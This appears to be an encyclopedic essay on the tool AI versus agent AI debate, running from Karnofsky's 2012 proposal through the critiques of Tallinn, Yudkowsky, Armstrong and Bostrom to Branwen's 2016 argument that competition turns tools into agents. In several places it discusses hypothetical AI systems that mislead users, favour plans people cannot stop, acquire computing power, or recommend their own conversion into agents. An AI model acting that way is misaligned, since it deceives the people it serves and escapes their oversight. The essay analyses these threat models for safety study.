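# Tool AI and agent AI: the forecast that tools would become agents, checked against language models

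## What a tool AI, an agent AI and a language model are

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for AI systems. A tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act. An agent AI chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the contrast in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, and proposed that advanced AI would and should be a tool. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition would turn tools into agents, because agents would be more capable and worth more money. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, have since become the usual basis for general-purpose AI, so they are now the main systems to check both forecasts against.

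Suppose a traveller tells three systems, "Get me to the airport by nine." A map application shows the fastest route, and the traveller drives it. A digital assistant finds a taxi, shows the price, and books it once the traveller presses "yes". A driverless car picks the traveller up and drives there. Most people would call the map a tool and the car an agent. They would hesitate over the assistant, with good reason, because "tool" and "agent" each imply several properties that don't have to occur together.

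### Four questions inside two words

One property is who executes the action. A traveller with the map still has to do all of the driving, while the car does it for them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of one program that recommends financial trades and another that makes them. Both programs could use the same calculation. By this measure the taxi assistant belongs with the car, because the software makes the booking, even though it waits for permission.

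Systems also differ in how many steps they take without review. The assistant stops before its one consequential step. A version that asked for approval once, then booked the taxi, checked the traveller in for the flight and moved a meeting, would take the same sort of action with much less supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades 30 commercial products on a five-level scale based on the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Many products span several levels. Ordinary chat can sit at the lowest level while a "deep research" mode in the same product reaches the third to the fifth. Some command-line agents asked for confirmation before they edited a file or ran a command. Some browser agents asked only at riskier points such as logins and payments, and Perplexity's Comet browser gave users no way to take part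 once a task had begun. On several business platforms, a person lays out the workflow by hand, and the finished agent then runs without human involvement whenever, for example, an email arrives.

An AI system can work for a long time without review and still change little in the world. Chan and colleagues give the example of compiling a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest. It makes many choices that nobody inspects, but it produces a document for someone to read, as a tool AI is supposed to do. Factory robots, by contrast, work for long stretches with no operator and physically move things, but Chan and colleagues say they lack agency because they operate within the confines of the factory and affect only the product they are making.

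A system can also be an agent in how it was trained, if its developers trained it on the results of its own actions. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot tell from the ride whether they did. The car's makers might have written its driving rules by hand, trained it to copy recordings of human drivers, or let it practise in a simulator and rewarded the trips that went well. Only the simulator method trains the system on the results of its own actions. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, learned from professional games and from playing against itself. If it is set up to show the move it rates highest to a human player, who then decides what to play, it is a tool in execution but an agent in training.

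Whether a system has goals that persist across tasks is the hardest of the four to observe, and it worried people most in 2012. The map's goal, if it has one, is gone once the route is on the screen. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) examined Karnofsky's distinction, and readers soon ran into the problem of persistence in their replies. One reader distinguished a tool from an oracle AI, which is confined to answering questions but is usually imagined as having goals of its own. Such an oracle would have the goal of answering questions in general, and so a motive to influence things outside the question it was asked. A tool would only report which plans score highest on that question.

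Another reader proposed a test case in which a program proves theorems as fast as it can, is free to write and run other programs inside a sealed virtual computer, and returns to its initial state after every problem. A critic called this program a tool because it has no goals that last beyond the current problem. The reader agreed but insisted that it was also an agent, because it works to maximise a utility function, which is a number measuring how good an outcome is. Their disagreement was about which property the word "agent" should refer to, rather than how the program behaves.

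Published definitions have the same problem. *Tool AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted his critique, contrasts a tool with "an agent with its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which combines execution and goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only that a thing perceive its environment and act on it, so a thermostat arguably qualifies. Two years later, Franklin and Graesser required that an agent pursue its "own agenda", which a driverless car taking a passenger to the airport arguably lacks.

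It is therefore more useful to say in which respects a system is an agent, and to what degree, because a system can have much of one property and little of another. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 0-to-5 scales, a Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality (the range of tasks it can handle). ChatGPT-3.5, the chat model OpenAI released in 2022, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute, because the car does far more unsupervised and can do far fewer kinds of task.

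### How developers train a language model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, so that it does better next time without anyone writing the rules it follows.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 1.39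 when *p* is 0.25, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. Over a large enough body of text, reducing the penalty requires the model to learn grammar, facts, and how people describe plans and carry them out.

During pretraining, a language model learns about actions from fixed text without taking any actions itself. If it wrongly predicts the end of a sentence about a taxi, the error doesn't affect anyone's trip or change the next sentence in the training data.

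A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Given "How do I get to the airport by nine?", it may well produce three more questions like those on a travel forum. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this mismatch to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their three-step remedy, applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, became the pattern for later chat models.

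The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt. Using these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. A fairly small amount of extra training therefore made the model much more usable.

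The last of those steps is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, describes a continuing exchange in which an agent selects actions and an environment responds with new situations and rewards. This differs from prediction in three ways that matter for the dispute. Training requires a score rather than the right answer, so the system can find methods that no human demonstrated. The system's own actions also determine what situations it meets next. Finally, the score may come late, so a driving program that is rewarded on reaching the airport has to work out, over many attempts, which of two hundred turns helped it get there.

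InstructGPT used reinforcement learning only in a limited sense. Its action was a whole answer, its environment was a network that predicted how much a contractor would like the answer, and the exchange ended there. Developers can also reward a model for what happens after it acts, for instance when a program it wrote passes its tests or a booking it attempted goes through. We therefore need to know what a model was rewarded for, not just whether it was trained with reinforcement learning.

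A system that makes predictions can also change what it predicts. Chan and colleagues cite work by Krueger and others on systems that predict what users will like. Depending on how developers run the training, such a system can end up shifting users' interests, which raises its score without making it better at predicting. Chan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning is only one way to create an agent, since models trained mainly on text can already produce plans.

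### The model and the scaffold

A language model outputs text, however its developers train it. It cannot press a button or move money itself, so other software has to read the text and act on it. This software, usually called a scaffold, is the ordinary code around the model that gives it context, runs the actions it names and returns the results.

In the airport case, the scaffold's instructions to the model might describe a taxi-booking function and the format for requesting it. The model then produces a line naming the function, the pick-up address and the time. The scaffold can display this line as a suggestion, in which case the traveller has a tool. It can also hold the line until the traveller approves it, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Or it can send the order straight to the taxi company and return the confirmation to the model as new text, after which the model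 may name another action. The model's weights and the line it first produces are the same in all three cases.

This is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the scaffold built onto it. The survey by Staufer and colleagues supports this: nearly all of its 30 products run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, yet they differ widely in what they may do unasked. Persistence can come from the scaffold too. A model's weights do not normally change between conversations, so unless the scaffold saves notes and supplies them later, each task begins from the same state. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider limited memory a severe obstacle to the pursuit of long-term goals. A scaffold that can write to a file can partly remove that obstacle. Training might also leave a model with tendencies that show up in every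 task, with or without notes.

A scaffold that runs every action a model outputs is of little use if those actions are bad, and training affects how good they are. Agentization, which means turning a system that only answers into one that acts over many steps, can therefore be done by adding software, training the model, or both.

The word "tool" has two meanings here. In "tool AI", the tool is the AI itself, which a person uses. A tool can also be a function that the AI uses, such as the taxi booking. The programmer Simon Willison uses this second meaning in his definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) Before settling on this definition, Willison had avoided the term "agent" because everyone he asked seemed to mean something different by it, and he once gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter. OpenAI's definition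 from October 2025, which he found vague, is a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". It doesn't specify the training or the number of steps.

### What would count as evidence

In April 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisited the forecasts. One participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems that generate text on request, but judged that Branwen was winning because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Both observations may be fair, but people can easily count the same few years as evidence for either side when nobody has set the criteria beforehand.

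The fact that companies build agents is weak evidence that Branwen was right, because we would expect to see agents on sale if he was right and would not be very surprised to see them if he was wrong. Karnofsky granted that some existing software could run in an "agent mode", and he discussed the possibility that people would build agents in a race for power. To illustrate with invented numbers, agents might have had a 99% chance of being on the market by now if competition favours them and a 90% chance if it does not. The ratio of those probabilities, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 1.1, so someone who began at even odds should move to about 52%. Surveys of interest have the same weakness. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but firms experiment with many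 things they later drop.

The evidence for Branwen's view would be much stronger if agents took over work that tools had been doing, either because they perform better or because customers choose them when both are available. If that outcome had a 60% chance under Branwen's view and a 10% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and observing it would raise a 50% probability that the view is right to about 86%. The cleanest test would use the same model throughout and vary only whether it is allowed to act. Comparing a new agent with an old chatbot would show little, since the newer model is probably better at everything. Another good test would be whether a model trained on the results of its actions gives better answers even when it can only answer questions.

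It would count against the forecast if buyers kept using tools when agents were available at a similar price, or kept a person approving each step long after the software allowed them to stop. It would also count against the forecast if models trained only on prediction answered as well as models that learned by acting. If tools survived because a government banned unsupervised agents, that would show that a ban can work, but it would be weak evidence about which design people choose when they are free to.

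Tools also do harm, so the claim that agents are more dangerous requires comparing the two. A chatbot typically does harm through a person who acts on its output. Staufer and colleagues give the example of someone deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent could break into a website directly. To test the claim, one would need to know both how many accidents agents cause and how many of the same actions a person would have allowed if shown the plan and able to refuse it.

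## The 2012 proposal to build AI as a tool

Karnofsky came to the idea of tool AI after people repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity he went on to criticise. The institute believed that someone might create a computer vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. It expected this computer to reshape the world to maximise the computer's utility function, and to wipe out humanity, or worse, unless its designers took great care over that function. The institute called a utility function "Friendly" if it was reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

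Karnofsky thought this remedy was itself extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if the institute wrote what it believed was an airtight argument that its AI was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. A tool would allow that correction because people would see each plan before anyone carried it out.

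### A program that ends in a report

Karnofsky had argued much of this out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who took the institute's warnings seriously. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke by phone on 10 May and then exchanged emails until 24 June. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted the whole framework. He thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, as the interviewer Robert Wiblin notes.)

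Karnofsky's idea was that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after different actions, its programmers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. On 18 May he sketched this as a short program. It is easiest to follow with the traveller who has to reach the airport by nine:

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the request into a scoring rule. The rule might reward arriving before nine and deduct something for cost.
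2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through a fixed list of things the traveller could do.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` estimates the outcome of each action from a fixed body of data. The motorway might get the traveller there at 8.40 and the train at 8.55.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` keeps the action if it beats the best one so far.
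6. `report($leading_action)` displays the winner, breaks it into parts, and shows what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions.

The tool searches for the action *a* that maximises *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *D* is the data, *f* predicts the outcome and *U* scores it. An agent could run the same search and differ only in its last line, which would carry out the highest-scoring action. The 2012 essay describes this contrast as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the plan's likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well.

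Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. He argued that the software does not act to maximise any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone. He thought every application he knew worked essentially the same way. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

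Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do more than existing people and computers could. That function worried Tallinn, who called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what such a system would do with a really hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He also asked what would guarantee that the calculation had no harmful side effects, such as taking over more and more matter to use as computing hardware. Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing several actions must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do. He saw no way for a formula applied to data to interfere with the world.

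Karnofsky was right about the program as he wrote it, which contains no line that acquires hardware. But nearly all of the intelligence would be inside the prediction function, and he had not said how that would work. He expected people to write it by hand, in which case they could check it for unwanted steps. He argued that trial and error could produce a superhuman chess player because a computer can simulate a game whose rules we know, but that learning general intelligence that way would seem to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He therefore thought programmers would have to understand general intelligence before they could code it. He had not considered the approach that developers of language models took, which was to train a network on a huge collection of text without writing the prediction rules or simulating the world.

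Tallinn also thought the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for what to do and then did it. His example was a query for which packets of data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program was probably easy to write but doubted that people would want one. He compared it to letting Google Maps drive your car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Waymo now sells rides in cars that plan a route and drive it, but it began only after years of testing. That fits another of Karnofsky's remarks, that people don't connect software to an acting agent until they are very confident that it is safe.

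Tallinn also suggested that competition would put groups under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless group to switch on such a system would probably use it to gain control of the world. His answer works only if one group wins quickly. If several companies sell similar systems for years, the pressure continues. Branwen later based his case on this kind of pressure.

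Neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn thought a tool would be safe in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. By the end of their discussion, Tallinn put the chance at less than 1% that the first general AI would be a tool, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AI. Karnofsky answered that any prediction can be made to look like a long chain of conditions. He also thought there was a strong possibility that they had "the whole framework wrong".

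### What Karnofsky claimed in 2012

The published essay makes five claims that later experience can test:

1. Tool mode should be our default picture of general AI, because practically all software can run as a tool and usually does.
2. Programmers can separate planning from execution. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering possible actions and scoring them before executing any.
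3. A tool has no reason to mislead its user. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but nothing in its instructions favours trickery.
4. A tool can show people its reasoning and predictions transparently.
5. Anyone who unleashes a general AI as an agent in order to gain power is ignoring common caution, which says not to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure that it will help rather than harm.

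Critics had told Karnofsky that a system needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that a tool could have a fixed set of simple, safe actions, such as sending queries to Google. If it needed anything more, it could report what it needed and why. People could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked as intended.

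This makes the proposal more practical but also harder to refute. It would allow an assistant that searches for taxis freely but asks before paying for one. It might also allow an assistant that pays without asking, if the company had first watched it make several thousand good bookings. Karnofsky set no limit on how far a system's autonomy could expand, and a system whose owners have removed every approval, one at a time, is an agent in execution. He did, however, require the evidence to come before the autonomy. We should therefore test his fifth claim by checking whether developers waited for that evidence, rather than whether agents exist.

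Karnofsky also took a narrow view of why people might build agents. He considered programmers who wanted to outrace their rivals to power, and thought the answer to them was security measures, since people that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too. He did not consider ordinary customers who would rather not approve every action. Readers noticed this omission almost immediately. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion thread about this part of the essay, one reader listed automatic cars, autopilots, trading algorithms and pacemakers as cases where people had handed over control because machines were faster or better, and predicted that tools would not remain mere tools for long.

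### Can a person check the plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later in 2012. He allowed that a tool might be the best design, but objected that Karnofsky's description in simple English hid the difficult parts. He said nobody had explained the four components needed for interpreting what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

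Finding a plan is harder than Karnofsky's loop suggests, because no program can go through all possible actions. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner has to take shortcuts, and its answer will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal.

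Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers proved that some positions need at least 20 moves, then took another 15 years to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the deep structure of the puzzle and writing new code, which is different from running the brain's ordinary planning ability faster. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool able to beat humanity's best plans would have to do original research and write its own programs before printing its report, which is far more than scoring a list of options.

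He thought the report was a serious problem too. If you ask a chess computer why it told you to move a pawn, the true answer is a search through billions of positions. Or a tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If scientists cannot work out how the protein will fold, they have to trust the tool on that central step. They could make the protein and test it, which is the kind of feedback Karnofsky valued. But some plans, such as a change to a country's laws, are much harder to try on a small scale.

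Karnofsky answered that people already manage this with ordinary software. Google Maps doesn't represent roads as a person does, and its users have no trouble with it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the winning program in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky's intuition was that its makers had good interfaces for doing so. Neither of them produced evidence about how well the makers understood their program, so they didn't settle the disagreement. The transparency claim looks weaker for the Netflix program than for Google Maps, which is an unusually easy case because a user can see at a glance that a route leads to the airport.

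Yudkowsky expected designers to respond by telling the system to prefer plans that people can understand. In an example he borrowed from a reader to show how this might go wrong, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, the system may tell the patient something false because the patient would do better by believing it.

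Karnofsky's program, as written, would not do this. It scores a treatment *a* by the treatment's predicted effects, *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), and writes its report afterwards. The system in the example scores a message *m* by what happens once the patient reads it, *U*(*f*(*m*, *D*)). A reader in the 2012 thread noticed that the pseudocode didn't specify whether the prediction function predicts what follows if humans carry out an action or what follows if the computer prints it. A misleading message has an advantage only in the second case.

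So the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead is true of some tools, depending on how developers select their reports. InstructGPT is a tool by the definition used here because it only answers questions. But its training selected reports by how people were likely to react to them, which is the condition Yudkowsky's argument requires. Experiments are needed to determine how far such training makes chat models misleading.

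Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software works as a tool by default. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and trading programs buy shares, all without asking a person first. He argued that most software acts without human advice, usually because the advice would cost too much or add too little, but that people overlook it and notice the software that talks to them.

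These are good counterexamples to the claim that software generally makes suggestions. They weaken Karnofsky's safety argument less, because a fuel controller does one narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly before they sell the car, and experience has justified its autonomy. But then tool mode describes how people treat software they don't yet trust, and we should expect them to abandon it for each task where the software proves reliable.

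### When the best plan is to let the tool act

Stuart Armstrong, who knew the institute's arguments well, thought the tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent. *Tools versus agents* begins with a case that favours Karnofsky. Asked to prevent human suffering, a system finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young. An agent might carry out the first, but a person shown both by a tool would choose the second. Armstrong objected that real plans would consist of steps such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so people would depend on the tool's summary to learn where those steps led. He argued that writing the rules for a good summary would pose the same difficulty as writing a Friendly utility function. People could not simply pick the best summaries either, because they would not know the plans being summarised.

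Armstrong then considered which plans would score well. A plan to murder a list of people one by one would fail, since its users would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. A plan only achieves its goal if people carry it through, so the search will favour plans that people never want to stop, or cannot stop in time. This problem is harder to escape than the one in the patient example because, even if nobody scores the tool's messages, a realistic forecast of a plan's results has to include whether people will follow it. A designer could tell the program to assume perfect obedience, but then it would recommend plans that fail when someone gets bored or frightened. People also don't want to stop good plans, so the danger depends on how often a bad plan looks good to the people reading it, and Armstrong had no estimate of that.

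In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he added a simpler argument. The best plan for reaching a goal makes efficient use of all the resources a person has, and the AI is one of those resources. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". If the traveller asked how to avoid missing any flight this year, a capable assistant might well recommend giving it access to a calendar and a bank card. If the assistant books taxis more reliably than the traveller does, this is sensible advice that requires no hidden motive.

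The traveller can also refuse this advice. Armstrong suggested that the tool might hide this part of the plan, depending on how its designers had programmed its preferences. Concealment would have to raise the plan's score, which again raises the question of whether the system predicts and exploits its reader's reaction. Commenters objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would not turn itself into something that never stops. The reply was that the tool can stop immediately after printing a plan, and the plan can still create an agent if someone follows it. That seems correct, and it means that Armstrong's argument does not require the tool to escape anyone's control, because an owner who likes the advice can make the change deliberately.

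The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tools in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), alongside oracles, "genies" that carry out requests, and "sovereigns" with an open-ended mandate to act in the world. He described a tool as a system not designed to pursue goals, and argued that a powerful enough search for solutions could produce goal-directed behaviour anyway. If a program also plans its own search, one efficient plan may be to obtain more computing power. Tallinn had worried about a similar side effect in 2011.

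Whether it could happen depends on what the program can search through. A route-finder's search can never lead to buying a server, however extensive it is, because its list of options contains only roads. Karnofsky's fixed list of actions gives the same protection. The protection is much weaker for a system that invents methods and runs its own code, which Yudkowsky thought a superhuman planner would need to do.

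Bostrom found further problems with oracles, which Branwen summarises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay on why competition would favour agents. An oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Both require a lasting goal of answering well, which Karnofsky's tool lacks by definition. Bostrom also noted that people can misuse an oracle that works perfectly, and Karnofsky had already acknowledged the same of tools.

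### Karnofsky's revision in 2016

By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to believe that the risk the institute worried about was real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled his earlier guess that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), explains why he gave up that guess. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that researchers were largely uninterested in these risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

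He also had technical reasons. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and about reinforcement learning. He now thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. He had known of these two possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

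In his pseudocode, a programmer writes out the options, predictions and scores, and could print any of them. But a network trained by reinforcement learning may go straight from a situation to an action, with no ranked list inside it to display.

That undermines the claim about transparency and half of the claim about separation. The other half still holds, because developers can hold back the action a trained network chooses until a person has seen it, as a scaffold does when it waits for the traveller to approve a taxi. The person sees the proposed action, but perhaps not the alternatives or the reasons. This approval is a weaker safeguard than Karnofsky had hoped, though it would still stop an obviously bad booking.

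Karnofsky gave one further, weaker reason. When *Superintelligence* appeared, he saw no AI researchers use anything like his distinction against it, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all. Their silence does show that the distinction was not the unstated reason for their lack of concern, but it is little evidence about whether tools are safer. In the same document, Karnofsky concluded that no field had real expertise in these risks and that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument. By that standard, he should also have been slower to discount his own argument because researchers had not used it.

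He did not withdraw it completely. Open Philanthropy's document states that the tool approach may still have potential, though he had come to see a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. The document does not retract the claim that a tool, if built, would be safer than an agent.

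## The 2016 argument that tools would become agents

In 2016, Karnofsky and Branwen published different reasons to doubt tool AI. Karnofsky had come to worry that people might be unable to build a good tool. Branwen thought that even if they could, they would replace it with an agent. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two independent arguments for this. The economic argument is that a person who has to approve every action slows a system down and eventually makes it worse. The intelligence argument is that a system able to act also learns more, so it beats a tool even at answering questions.

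The "want" in Branwen's title is a figure of speech. In his argument, the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from customers, rival companies and armies, whatever the tools recommend. In Armstrong's similarly named *Tools want to become agents*, a tool's advice leads its owner to turn it into an agent.

Branwen has kept revising the essay, so not everything in it is a forecast from 2016. His newsletter *August 2016 News* already used the phrase "Tool AIs want to become agent AIs" to comment on an article about military robots, and the list of 2016 writing on Gwern's website includes the essay. But the current text also mentions GPT-3 and GPT-4, a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommendations, and research from as late as 2022, which he must have added later. The core of both arguments relies only on what was known in 2016, but Branwen doesn't date individual passages, so it is safest to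 credit him in 2016 with the thesis but not with any particular wording.

### The person who approves each step sets the speed limit

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a whole job becomes when they speed up part of it:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*p* is the share of the original time that goes to the improved part, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a person's checks take half the time of each decision and a program's work takes the other half, so *p* is 0.5. Even if the program becomes infinitely fast, *S* is only 1/0.5, or 2. If the checks take 10% of the time, *p* is 0.9 and the maximum speed-up is tenfold. Branwen uses the 50% case. In his own 10% example, engineers perfect a step that took 10% of the time, rather than 90%, so output rises by about 11% (he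 says 10%).

Human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. If a program takes nine minutes to prepare something and a person takes one minute to check it, dropping the check makes the process only 11% faster. If a better program needs one minute, dropping the check doubles the speed, and if it needs six seconds, the process becomes eleven times faster. Branwen concluded that a company might then replace the reviewer with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

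Amdahl's law describes a single job whose steps happen one after another. When jobs are independent, ten people can check ten of them at once, and the limit becomes wages rather than time. Adding people does not help a high-frequency trading firm, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a program decides in 50 microseconds and a trader needs a quarter of a second just to react, removing the trader makes each decision about 5,000 times faster.

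Branwen was therefore unsurprised that Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its trading software malfunctioned. He thought no firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so people would struggle to step in before the losses mounted. Still, trading programs are a narrow kind of agent. They act without approval, but they only place orders, and a firm can cap the size of those orders.

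Branwen wrote that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that operational pressure was turning their approval into a formality. He expected the Pentagon to slide towards fully autonomous drones to stay ahead of Russia and China. A later addition reports that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only after the event. Those papers show only that officials were considering the change.

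Branwen's best evidence that a reviewer can make decisions worse, as well as slower, is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to several programs and chose among their suggestions, which still won games. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings in advance.

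Chess is an unusually favourable case for agents because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone reviewing a travel plan may know something about the goal that the program wasn't given, for instance that they would rather miss a meeting than fly overnight. Branwen's other example of harmful review, pilots overseeing an autopilot, is weaker. He notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that these pilots make flights safer on balance, but accident counts leave out the flights that pilots saved.

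Whether checking an assistant's work is worthwhile depends on how often it errs and how much a mistake costs, as well as how long the check takes. Suppose an assistant books the wrong taxi once in 100 times, each mistake costs $30, and the traveller catches four mistakes in five by checking. Checking then saves an average of 24 cents per booking. If it takes 30 seconds and the traveller's time is worth $20 an hour, it costs 17 cents, so it is barely worthwhile. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000, checking saves only 2.4 cents and is no longer worthwhile. But if the assistant is transferring $20,000 and a mistake would lose all of it, checking at the lower error rate still saves an average of $16 per transfer. On these invented numbers, we should expect people to stop approving actions task by task, starting where mistakes are cheap.

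Branwen wrote that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters, and the danger of many systems failing together might slow or stop the adoption of agents. His example of a joint failure is someone hacking a whole fleet of drones. The risk of such failures is especially hard to estimate because a year of good performance is little evidence of how likely they are. He added that "the pressure will always be there", which is hard to test because it is compatible with agents replacing tools next year or never. His more definite prediction was that people would systematically prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse.

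### Why acting might improve the answers

Branwen considered the intelligence argument more important. It starts from the fact that some information is much more useful than the rest. A network that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another photograph of a dog. If it can select photographs of cats instead, it will learn more from the same number of photographs.

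Researchers call this active learning, and in simple cases we can calculate the benefit. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. If you test doses at random, you need about 2,000 tests to locate the threshold to within a milligram. If you always test the middle of the remaining range, you need ten, because each result halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reducing the error to ε takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε with random testing and to log(1/ε) with halving. Branwen takes this result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles and describes the setting as a toy problem.

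A person can still carry out these tests. The program could propose a dose, wait for a laboratory to try it, and use the result to choose the next one. Letting the program operate the equipment would be faster, but a person would have to approve only ten tests instead of 2,000. A system can therefore provide this benefit without executing its own actions, and Amdahl's law again determines how much the person slows the work.

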